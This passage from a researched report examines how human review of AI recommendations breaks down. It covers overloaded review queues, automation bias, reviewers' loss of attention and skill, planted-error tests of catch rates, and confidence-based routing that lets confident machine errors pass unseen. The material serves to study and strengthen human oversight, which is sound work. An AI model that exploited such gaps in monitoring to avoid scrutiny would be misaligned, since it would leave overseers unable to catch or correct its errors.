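where $\rho$ is the load, $m$ is the average time per case, and $c^2$ measures how much the times vary. It is 0 if every case takes equally long and 1 for the exponential distribution. Errors that reviewers miss can come back as rework, so a case handled with AI may take either very little human time or a great deal. In one of their illustrations, a task takes people an hour by hand and 51 minutes on average with AI, but $c^2$ rises from 0.10 to 1.25. If 0.6 tasks arrive per hour, the average wait increases from about 50 minutes to an hour, even though the average task has become quicker. Above about 0.76 tasks per hour, AI shortens the wait, because the manual system is then close to overload. These figures are assumptions, not measurements from a workplace.

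Unlike the reviewer in the simple formula, people also change their pace as their workload changes. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* found that hospital porters took 30 seconds less to move a patient when their load rose by 20%. Heart and chest surgery patients also left the hospital sooner when the load increased, but they stayed longer and received worse care when staff were overworked for long periods. If a review office is at 99% load and its queue is much shorter than the formulas predict, its reviewers have probably started spending less time on each case.

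Checking less can be a rational choice, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, and Bartolucci and Vivo add the effect of the queue. A reviewer who weighs the cost of errors against the delay to other cases will check a draft only if its apparent chance of being wrong exceeds

$$\pi^*=\frac{\theta}{\kappa K}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the loss from using more reviewer time, $\kappa$ is how quickly checking removes errors, and $K$ is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises $\theta$ and therefore the threshold. In the paper's example, an increase in the share of risky drafts raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then lets through a draft with a one-in-four chance of error, even though risky drafts have become more common.

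### What an organisation can do when too much arrives

As long as cases arrive faster than people can review them, the backlog keeps growing. If the agency insists on ten minutes per case, the backlog will grow by 9,280 cases a day. After a five-day week, the agency will have 46,400 unread cases, or about 64 days' work.

The agency can avoid the backlog by cutting review time to 43 seconds a case, or by reviewing only 720 cases and letting the recommendation stand in the rest. It could also hire another 258 reviewers or reduce incoming cases, for example by capping submissions. *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry* (Oliva, 2001) adds the option of longer hours, which have the same effect as extra staff until people tire. Putting urgent cases first only changes who waits, because the amount of work stays the same.

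Hiring may only postpone the overload. If cases grow by a fixed percentage each year and staff by a fixed number, there will eventually be more cases than the staff can review. Naito calculates that, with cases growing by 30% a year and no other change in staffing, doubling capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years. The argument is strongest where anyone can easily submit a case. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital may be able to keep up by hiring if the number of patients determines the number of scans.

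Organisations can also try to raise capacity by giving reviewers AI assistance. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found that those who had adopted AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up. People who are already struggling may be more likely to adopt it, so the result doesn't show that the tools are useless.

Spending less time on each case is the easiest response to an excessive caseload and the hardest to notice. A backlog appears in the weekly figures, new staff need a budget, and leaving cases unreviewed may openly break a rule. But a reviewer can spend less time on a file without asking anyone, and the figures for completed cases will improve.

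Oliva observed this in a British bank's lending centre, where managers expected staff to finish every task within 24 hours. When work pressure rose by 5%, staff increased their effort by 1.8% and cut the time per task by 3.2%. Fourteen of the 15 loan officers interviewed admitted that under pressure they put less effort into documenting transactions and selling additional products. Extra staff came too late to prevent this. Managers took about four months to adjust their estimates of how many staff they needed, recruitment took another seven, and new employees were at first only 35% as productive as experienced ones.

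Managers then took the shorter times as a gain in productivity and lowered their estimate of how many staff they needed, which put more pressure on those who remained. *Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* (Oliva and Sterman, 2001) suggests that whole industries can get stuck in this cycle. The account of the lending centre relies partly on a simulation fitted to that one workplace. The bank could at least have noticed the lost sales, whereas a benefits agency has no comparable figure for claims it wrongly refused.

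Shorter reviews can also push decisions in one direction. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) studied 1.4 million US patent applications. The patent office gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. The study followed the same examiners through their promotions and controlled for years of experience. Halving the time raised the share of applications granted by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. With less time, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer of the rejections that take longest to justify.

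Examiners must grant a patent unless they give grounds for rejecting it, so those who ran short of time tended to grant, which required no explanation. An agency that requires written reasons only for overrides could similarly expect its reviewers to accept more of the machine's recommendations when they are short of time. Promotion to the highest grades also brings less supervision, which might explain part of the increase in grants, but promotions at lower grades also reduce examiners' time without changing their supervision.

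### Warning signs in workload records

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for Australia's industry department, uses the term *oversight saturation* for when AI agents act faster and on a larger scale than their human overseers can follow. Automation bias and fatigue from repeated approval requests can make reviewers check less carefully long before any visible failure, and reviewers may eventually lose the skill to judge the output.

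Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum caseload per reviewer for each level of risk. They would track how long cases have been in the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, the share of cases passed to someone more senior, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, and the *override rate* (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change). When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers.

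Seconds per review is the easiest of these figures to interpret, because reading a file takes some minimum amount of time. At one US health insurer, doctors reportedly averaged 1.2 seconds per claim. But an average can hide large differences between cases. The agency's 43 seconds could mean that reviewers glance at every case, or that they spend ten seconds on each of 9,500 cases and about 11 minutes on each of the other 500. In the second situation, 500 cases get a real review, so the agency needs to look at the whole spread of times.

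Another sign is approvals in bulk, such as 50 within a minute or a rush at the end of each shift. Some reviewers read their cases first and sign them together later, so the agency should also check when they opened the files.

The override rate is most informative when the agency compares busy days with quiet ones. Suppose reviewers change 6% of recommendations on quiet days and 2% on busy days. If the software and the mix of cases are the same, then on busy days reviewers approve about four recommendations per hundred that they would have changed on a quiet day. Busy days may bring easier cases, such as routine renewals, which would explain some of the difference, or harder ones, in which case the comparison understates the problem.

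A fall in overrides over several months is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes halved, and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues suspect that they were looking less closely at the AI-written code, since comments fell most among people whose approvals rose most. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and the data include no direct measure of code quality.

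The median time between a change's submission and its review more than tripled, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think most of this was waiting time. An organisation that recorded only when a case arrived and when someone approved it could therefore mistake a longer queue for more careful review.

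## Testing whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

A benefits reviewer with ten minutes per file would have time to find a wrong recommendation but might still approve it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who supervise automatic plants and aircraft overlook faults. Their attention fades as they watch the machine, and they stop practising the skills needed to recognise a fault and deal with it.

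Huang and colleagues use a formula for how the chance of detecting an error depends on effort. In its usual form it is

$$\phi(s)=1-e^{-\alpha s},$$

where $s$ is the effort spent on checking and $\alpha$ is the reviewer's ability to find this machine's errors. If effort means minutes, a reviewer who catches half of the errors in ten minutes would catch three-quarters in twenty. A reviewer with a quarter of that ability would catch 16% in ten minutes and need forty to catch half. Two reviewers with the same time per case can therefore have very different catch rates. The formula is an assumption and probably an optimistic one, because it implies that anyone with some ability will find every error eventually.

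### Physicians and a failing AI

In an experiment published in November 2026, participants missed many of an AI's errors even though they could replay each heart recording as often as they liked. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. Each participant judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right 96% of the time in tests, but they set the accuracy of its advice to 90% in the first block, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

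Half of the participants saw the AI's advice before they answered. The other half had to answer first and could then revise. Psychologists call requiring an answer first "cognitive forcing", and it is meant to stop people from simply adopting the machine's answer.

Average accuracy fell from 81.5% in the first block to 58.3% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58.3% of the AI's errors, not much better than the half or so they would have caught by ignoring it and tossing a coin. Those who answered first caught 52.1%, and those who saw the advice first caught 64.6%. This 12.5-point gap is weak evidence that answering first does harm, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, but there is no sign in the results that answering first helped.

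In the group that answered before seeing the AI's advice, first answers did not get significantly worse from block to block. These participants could still judge the sounds, but they gave up some correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system began to doubt themselves. Only six of the 48 reported noticing that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly.

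Participants in this laboratory task had no patient to examine and no other medical information to consult. A physician seeing a patient would have more evidence to check the AI against. The AI also failed faster and more completely than most real systems would, and a slower fault might be even harder to notice. The mismatched pictures and the 0% accuracy were introduced together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the result.

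### Following advice that is wrong

The physicians' behaviour is consistent with automation bias, and an earlier study of mammograms found a larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers staged the suggestions, and a hospital would probably not keep a product that was wrong in 30% of cases, so these percentages aren't estimates of what happens in hospitals.

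The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's errors when correcting them took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI.

Explaining a machine's recommendations may not help reviewers notice the bad ones. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, a deliberately biased AI reduced clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

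People can still benefit from a machine's advice. *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification* tested physicians who classified deposits in neck arteries from written reports. Junior physicians made one common mistake 88 times without help and 21 times with advice from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. But in 33 of their 800 readings, they were right without the AI and wrong with it, mostly in borderline cases. The advice reduced that one kind of mistake by 67, more than the 33 errors it caused in total. Anyone who looked only at the improvement would miss the new errors, which a later reviewer would have to catch.

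### Watching for errors that rarely come

Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a reviewer who has not taken in a file can still tick a box to confirm having read it.

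Reviewers may also pay less attention because the machine is good, as Athey and colleagues predicted. Dell'Acqua tested this on 181 professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Each judged 44 job applications, 12 for practice and then 32 that counted towards the results. The applications came from an international survey that had also measured the applicants' mathematical skill. Some recruiters got no AI advice, and the others worked with an AI that they knew was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time.

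The experiment offers only thin evidence that better AI makes people perform worse, though it is often cited as proof. Recruiters were right in 72.3% of cases without AI, about 75.4% with the weaker AI and about 74.4% with the 85%-accurate one. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two AIs ($p = 0.52$). The weaker AI had a clearer advantage when Dell'Acqua also counted recruiters' confidence in each answer, but that result was borderline statistically significant.

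The result for time is more convincing. Recruiters without AI spent an average of 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent no more than that, while those with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds more but did not open significantly more sections of each application. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One was said to have performed "well" and the other "very well", so the recruiters may have reacted to those words.

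Reviewers get little practice in recognising rare errors, which makes the problem worse. A benefits reviewer who examines 36 files a day encounters about five errors every two days if the machine is wrong in 7% of cases, but only one about every 28 working days if it is wrong in 0.1%. Bainbridge expected that operators would not watch a display if the computer was very unlikely to fail, and recommended automatic alarms for rare events. In the experiments on heart sounds, mammograms and job applications, the imperfect systems were wrong in at least a tenth of cases. Reviewers of a highly reliable system may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than the participants did.

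### Too many alarms and too little practice

An alarm helps only if people still respond to it. Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing red lights would confuse operators instead of helping them. False alarms add to the problem, and their number depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that have what the software is looking for. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites a pooled analysis of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The software flagged 88% of scans with a clot and cleared 86% of those without. If one scan in ten shows a clot, the software raises 88 true alarms and 126 false ones per 1,000 scans. A radiologist who learns that most alarms are false may check all of them less carefully.

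Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied such software at a large US hospital system, where 389 radiologists read 117,063 scans. When the software found a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert. The researchers tracked how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the alerts to look at them. Radiologists who did this for 8% of alerts and those who did it for 45% both agreed with the software's positive findings 81% of the time. A middle group, who did it for 26%, agreed 91% of the time. The researchers think that the radiologists who looked least were bypassing the alerts and those who looked most were examining them critically, which would mean that the two groups agreed equally often for opposite reasons.

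Loss of skill takes longer to show. Bainbridge observed that a formerly experienced operator who has only monitored an automatic process for some time "may now be an inexperienced one". People retrieve knowledge less easily when they rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results, which classroom teaching does not replace. Early automatic plants did well partly because the people monitoring them had once run the process by hand, an advantage that later generations of operators would not have. Operators also usually need more skill when something goes wrong than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems might need the greatest investment in training.

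One of her remedies was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. A benefits office could similarly have reviewers decide a few files each week without seeing the recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues, citing an observational study of colonoscopy, warn that long reliance on accurate AI may erode diagnostic skill. They suggest that making physicians answer first might preserve that skill, even though it did not improve performance in their experiment.

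### Overruling advice that is right

Reviewers can also do harm by rejecting correct recommendations. The recruiters with the 85% AI overruled it in about 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only 15%, and they were about 74% accurate. They must have overruled it wrongly in about 18 of every 100 cases and rightly in about eight. As Collins points out, they would have done better by accepting all its advice. With the 75% AI, good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out.

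The physicians in the heart-sound study made the same mistake in the first block, when the AI was right in 90% of cases and they were right in 81%. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested five cardiologists on 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI identified all 100 severe cases, but the cardiologists' diagnosis rates did not improve when they used it, so they must have rejected some of its correct findings. The AI did help them report faster and agree with each other more.

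In an experiment first reported in 2023, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test. Showing the radiologists the AI's predictions did not make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

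Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, which the paper calls "automation neglect". They also treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both they and the AI had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a patient is as likely to be ill as healthy, and a shadow on the film makes illness three times as likely as health. If the radiologist and the AI had each found separate evidence of that strength, the odds of illness would be nine to one, a 90% chance, but if both are reacting to the same shadow, the odds are still three to one, a 75% chance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a later experiment on how people use AI advice, also found automation neglect.

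With the mammograms, by contrast, radiologists gave the machine too much weight. One possible reason for the difference is that Dratsch and colleagues showed a single category after ten correct suggestions in a row, while Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities. The same person may also make both errors, following the machine when it is wrong and overruling it when it is right. Urging reviewers to be more sceptical would then reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

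*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95% of the arrangements studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

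The effect of combining people with an AI depended on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One of the experiments shows both patterns with the same design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

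AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so people are no longer more accurate than AI on many tasks where they used to be. On those tasks, a reviewer who once improved the results may now make them worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to the reviewers, though, because the researchers knew afterwards whether the person or the AI was better, and an organisation that hasn't measured both can't choose the better one.

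### When reviewers do add something

Reviewers are most likely to help when they have information that the machine lacks. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI had only the X-ray. Giving radiologists the patient's history, vital signs and laboratory results brought their estimates slightly closer to the specialists' view, by 4%. The loan officers mentioned earlier also did more good when they asked borrowers for facts that the software did not have.

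People may sometimes add something even when they see the same data as the algorithm. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes testing this by finding groups of cases that the available algorithms cannot tell apart, then checking whether people can. If radiologists can separate sick patients from healthy ones within such a group, their judgement contains information the algorithms have missed. The paper applies this test to eight leading algorithms for reading chest X-rays. An organisation could do the same with its own past cases if it knows the correct outcomes. Comparing average performance would not be enough, because a reviewer who is worse overall may still be better on one kind of case.

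Overrides can also limit the damage when a machine fails. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI alone would have got every case wrong, while the physicians got 58% right. They were also more accurate than the AI in the second and third blocks. Review helped in those blocks, although the physicians would have done even better without the AI.

It is harder to tell whether overrides help in everyday work. At the hospital studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the software flagged in its first year and 12% in the second. The researchers can't tell whether the radiologists had learned that the software was usually right or had stopped questioning it. Patients' death rates stayed about the same after the hospital adopted the software, which is mildly reassuring, but many wrong readings would not change a death rate.

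Follow-up scans give some further evidence. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the software had not found and the patient was scanned again within 30 days, the radiologist and the software agreed in 54% of cases that there was no longer a clot or had never been one. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have dissolved between scans. Only 3.8% of patients had a second scan, presumably because their doctors had reasons to order one, and nobody knows what a second scan would have shown for the others.

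### Why an override rate proves so little

An organisation that cannot check outcomes may be tempted to judge its reviewers by how often they disagree with the machine. The override rate $r$ depends on three quantities:

$$r=\varepsilon c+(1-\varepsilon)w,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the machine's error rate, $c$ is the catch rate and $w$ is the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly change. Very different offices can have the same $r$. In each row below, reviewers override 100 of 10,000 recommendations, or 1%. The last column assumes that overriding an error leads to the right outcome and overriding a correct recommendation leads to a wrong one.

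| Office | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Correct recommendations changed | Catch rate | Wrong outcomes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good machine, careful reviewers | 100 | 95 | 5 | 95% | 10 |
| Poor machine, reviewers who rarely look | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 10% | 900 |
| Good machine, overrides made almost at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 198 |

In the last office, review nearly doubles the number of wrong outcomes. An organisation can interpret the 1% override rate only if it also knows the machine's error rate. If experts examine a random sample of cases and find that 10% of the recommendations are wrong, reviewers who override 1% catch at most a tenth of the errors.

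Even reviewers who catch most of the machine's errors can create more errors than they correct. Suppose they catch 80% of errors and wrongly change only 1% of correct recommendations. If the machine is wrong in 1% of cases, then out of 10,000 cases they correct 80 errors and create 99 new ones. If it is wrong in 7%, they correct 560 and create 93. The office may still want the review in the first situation if a missed error does much more harm than a wrongful override, as when the machine's errors deny people food or rent and the reviewers' errors only delay a payment.

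### Planting errors in the queue

An organisation can measure $c$ and $w$ most directly by giving reviewers cases whose correct outcomes it already knows. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI in drug development, treats human review as a control whose effectiveness needs direct evaluation. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, suggests that any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard should plant known errors and measure how many of them reviewers catch. The heart-sound and recruitment experiments show that the test also needs correct recommendations, so that the organisation can count wrongful overrides.

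A benefits agency could take closed cases, change the names and dates, and have several experienced officials agree on the right outcome for each. It would then attach a wrong recommendation to some cases and a correct one to others. The agency can use errors that claimants exposed on appeal, but it should add some that are harder to see, since somebody noticed the ones that were appealed. A few files should also contain a fact that the machine could not use, such as a letter explaining a missing payment, to test whether reviewers apply the knowledge they are there to provide. The agency should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. It also has to stop any test outcome from reaching a real claimant.

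Suppose the agency's 20 reviewers examine 720 cases a day, and it plants five wrong recommendations and 15 correct ones among them. Reviewing the planted cases takes about three hours and twenty minutes of the reviewers' 120 hours. After 20 working days, the reviewers will have seen 100 planted errors and 300 planted correct recommendations. If they catch 60 of the errors and wrongly change 12 of the correct recommendations, the catch rate is 60% and the wrongful override rate is 4%. With a sample of this size, the true catch rate is probably between about 50% and 70%. If they had caught 12 of only 20 planted errors, the range would be about 39% to 78%. Each reviewer will have seen only about five planted errors, which is far too few to rank individuals.

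The agency should not plant so many errors that they become much more common than usual. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. Reviewers might also look harder during the test than at other times. If the machine is wrong in 7% of cases, reviewers see about 50 errors a day, and five more will hardly matter. If it is wrong in 0.1%, they see fewer than one a day, and five more would make errors about eight times as common. Planting one a week would avoid this but would take almost two years to reach 100. For a very reliable machine, the agency may have to accept the faster test and assume that the result is probably higher than the everyday catch rate.

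A test in a quiet room with no queue measures what reviewers are able to catch, which may be more than they catch in their daily work. To measure their usual performance, the agency can plant errors in the normal queue, on busy days as well as quiet ones. If the catch rate falls from 60% on quiet days to 45% on busy ones, the agency needs about 170 planted errors on each kind of day to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall.

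Comparing catch rates under different conditions can show why reviewers miss errors. If they catch 80% of errors in the quiet room and 30% at their normal workload, they probably need fewer cases. If they catch 30% in both, more time is unlikely to help much, and they may lack the skill or information to judge the cases. A catch rate that falls during each shift suggests that reviewers are losing attention. The agency could also ask some reviewers to decide the planted cases without seeing a recommendation. If they get most of these right but accept wrong recommendations on the same cases, they are deferring to the machine.

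Reviewers might instead recognise an error and approve it anyway, because an override would slow them down and count against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers with cases known to be wrong, and making sure that overrides don't harm reviewers' careers where managers measure output. The agency can check whether reviewers knowingly approved errors by asking them privately, after the test, what they thought of the recommendations they approved.

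## Choosing which decisions a person sees

The benefits agency that receives 10,000 recommendations a day has time to review 720 of them. If the software is wrong in 7% of cases, it makes 700 errors a day. A random 720 cases would contain about 50 of those errors, and reviewers with a 60% catch rate would correct 30. The other 670 errors would go through. To do better with the same staff and software, the agency has to choose its 720 cases better than at random or reduce the number of cases it decides.

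### Choosing by stakes or by outcome

The agency could have a person approve every case in which a mistake would be very harmful or hard to undo, such as ending a family's only income. This works when such cases are few and staff can recognise them from the facts without relying on the machine. If 400 cases a day qualify, they take 67 of the reviewers' 120 hours, which leaves time for 320 others. The rule fails when the category keeps growing. Every scandal gives managers a reason to add another kind of case, and they rarely have a reason to remove one. Once 2,000 cases a day count as high-stakes, reviewers have less than four minutes for each. A cut-off based on money can also miss serious harm, because a sum too small to matter to the agency may be a claimant's food for the month.

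Another rule is to let the machine approve claims by itself and have people check only adverse outcomes, such as refusals, cuts and investigations. This suits decisions where a wrong "yes" does little harm. But nobody checks the approved claims, so the agency could overpay people for years and later demand the money back from claimants who have spent it. The rule also depends on what the agency counts as adverse. If the machine awards someone half of what they are due, the file may be marked "approved" and never reach a reviewer.

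### Letting decisions stand unless someone objects

Under a veto period, the machine's decision takes effect after a set time, such as 24 hours, unless a reviewer stops it. This suits decisions where a short delay is harmless and serious mistakes are easy to spot, such as a payment 20 times the usual size. But decisions take effect even if nobody has reviewed them. If 10,000 cases arrive each day and reviewers have time for 720, most veto periods will end before anyone opens the file. Extending the period from one day to five doesn't help, because it adds no reviewer hours. The agency should at least record whether anyone opened each file in time, so it can distinguish cases a reviewer accepted from cases nobody read.

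The agency could also decide everything automatically and have people review only appeals. Claimants then choose which cases people review, and they often know facts that the machine lacks. Suppose the machine refuses 1,000 claims a day, 100 of them wrongly, and 20% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 5% of the others. At 40 minutes each, the 65 appeals take 43 hours. Spending ten minutes on each of the 1,000 refusals would take 167 hours, more than the reviewers have.

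However, appeals can correct at most 20 of the 100 errors, while reviewers who caught 60% would correct 60. Claimants who don't appeal may be ill, or may not know that the decision was wrong, so the people who most need help may be the least likely to get it. Hardly anyone appeals against an overpayment. Appeals work best when people can easily understand and challenge a decision and the agency can fully reverse its effects, which it can't do if, for example, a claimant has been evicted by the time a back payment arrives three months later.

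### Sending uncertain cases to people

Many organisations prefer to use the machine's confidence scores to choose which cases people see. This suits large numbers of similar cases, provided the organisation knows the correct outcomes for enough of them to test the scores.

The method starts with a *calibrated* score, meaning that about 90% of the recommendations scored at 90% are right. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that a score calibrated for parts of a document may not be calibrated for the whole. If a program has a 99% chance of reading each of ten figures in a claimant's papers correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that it reads all ten correctly is only about 90%.

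The organisation then sets a routing threshold, the score below which a case goes to a person. Let $q$ be the chance that the recommendation is right, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a review and $r_H$ the chance that the case is still wrong after review. Letting the recommendation stand costs $(1-q)L$ on average, and reviewing it costs $c+r_HL$. Review is therefore the cheaper choice when

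$$q<1-r_H-\frac{c}{L}.$$

The threshold for review should depend on how much harm an error would do. Suppose a wrongful refusal does $2,000 of harm and a wrongful payment does $200. If a review costs $8 and leaves a 3% chance of error, the agency should review refusals that score below 96.6% and payments that score below 93%. A refusal scored at 95% would then go to a person, while a payment with the same score would take effect without review.

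The formula treats $r_H$ as fixed, but more errors remain after review when the recommendations contain more errors to begin with. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 4% of correct recommendations, the thresholds fall to about 93% for refusals and 87.5% for payments. Less reliable reviewers should see fewer cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes for simplicity that reviewers are always right, which makes review look more useful than it is.

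The costs may favour a threshold that sends people more cases than they can handle. If 1,500 cases a day fall below it and the agency can review only 720, the agency has to hire staff or lower the threshold until reviewers can keep up. Counting cases can be misleading because uncertain cases tend to take longer. If each takes 15 minutes instead of ten, the agency can review only 480 a day. Lonkar allows for this by setting the limit in reviewer-hours. If no threshold meets both the error limit and the staffing limit, the system does not qualify to decide cases on its own, and the organisation should not relax the threshold after seeing the test results.

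Experts can grade a sample of the machine's answers to find out what each threshold would do. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses these grades to automate as much work as possible while controlling the error rate among the answers that no person checks. A larger sample can reduce later review. In tests of AI systems that judge other systems' answers, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that increasing the number of calibration cases from 96 to 384 cut the median share of cases escalated from 32% to 13%, while the measured risk fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

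### When almost every alert is false

A threshold can create a lot of work for reviewers when the machine is looking for something rare, even if the machine is usually right. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 transactions a day, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are fraudulent. Its detector flags 95% of the frauds and clears 99% of the honest transactions. It therefore flags 950 frauds and 9,990 honest transactions each day, so only 8.7% of its 10,940 alerts are real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes 912 hours, or about 152 reviewers working six hours a day.

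This happens because fraud is rare, not because the detector is poor. If 1% of transactions were fraudulent, the same detector would raise 19,400 alerts, and 49% of them would be actual fraud.

The bank can raise or lower the score at which it flags a transaction. The stricter and looser settings below are invented to show the trade-off.

| Setting | Frauds flagged | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed | Frauds no one sees |
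|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 800 | 1,998 | 28.6% | 39 | 200 |
| Original | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% | 152 | 50 |
| Looser | 990 | 49,950 | 1.9% | 708 | 10 |

Moving from the stricter setting to the original one flags 150 more frauds and adds 8,142 alerts, or about 54 alerts for each extra fraud. If reviewers cost $30 an hour, each extra fraud costs $136 to find, which is probably worth paying. Moving from the original setting to the looser one flags only 40 more frauds and adds 40,000 alerts. Each of those frauds costs $2,500 to find, which is worth paying only if finding one prevents a larger loss on average. Both figures are correct only if reviewers recognise every fraud they see. If they recognise 60%, the costs rise to $226 and about $4,200. These costs also leave out the effect on customers whose honest payments the bank holds up.

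A bank with 50 reviewers can't review alerts properly at the original setting, because its staff would have about 99 seconds for each one instead of five minutes. They might well catch more fraud at the stricter setting, even though the detector flags 150 fewer frauds, because they would have time to look at the ones it does flag.

### Errors the machine is sure about

The main weakness of routing by confidence is that a confident error never reaches a person. If the rules for a housing benefit change on 1 January and nobody updates the software, it will keep applying the old rules with the same high confidence scores as in December. The agency will still send reviewers the usual cases, such as those with blurry documents or unusual family arrangements. Every claimant affected by the change could get the wrong amount without a reviewer seeing any of their files.

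Decisions with low confidence scores contain a disproportionate share of the errors. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested software that judges whether a text is favourable to a person or organisation it mentions. In one collection of texts, the software was wrong in 13.2% of cases overall but in 42.2% of the tenth it was least confident about. In another, the figures were 7.6% and 33.6%. But that tenth contained only about 32% of all the errors in the first collection and 44% in the second, so even a perfect reviewer who checked all of it would have missed more than half of the errors.

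Confidence is more informative in some systems than in others. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that one model's confidence was useful for choosing which content decisions to review, while another's was less reliable even where its probabilities looked competitive on a standard measure. Confidence may also be a poor guide just when a reviewer wants one. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), human experts and AI agents competed together in a quiz game, and the AI's stated confidence was close to useless when the two disagreed.

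An organisation can partly make up for this by sending some cases to people regardless of score, such as the first few hundred after a change in the law. It also needs to check random cases above the threshold, because otherwise it could not find the errors there.

### Two systems with the same accuracy

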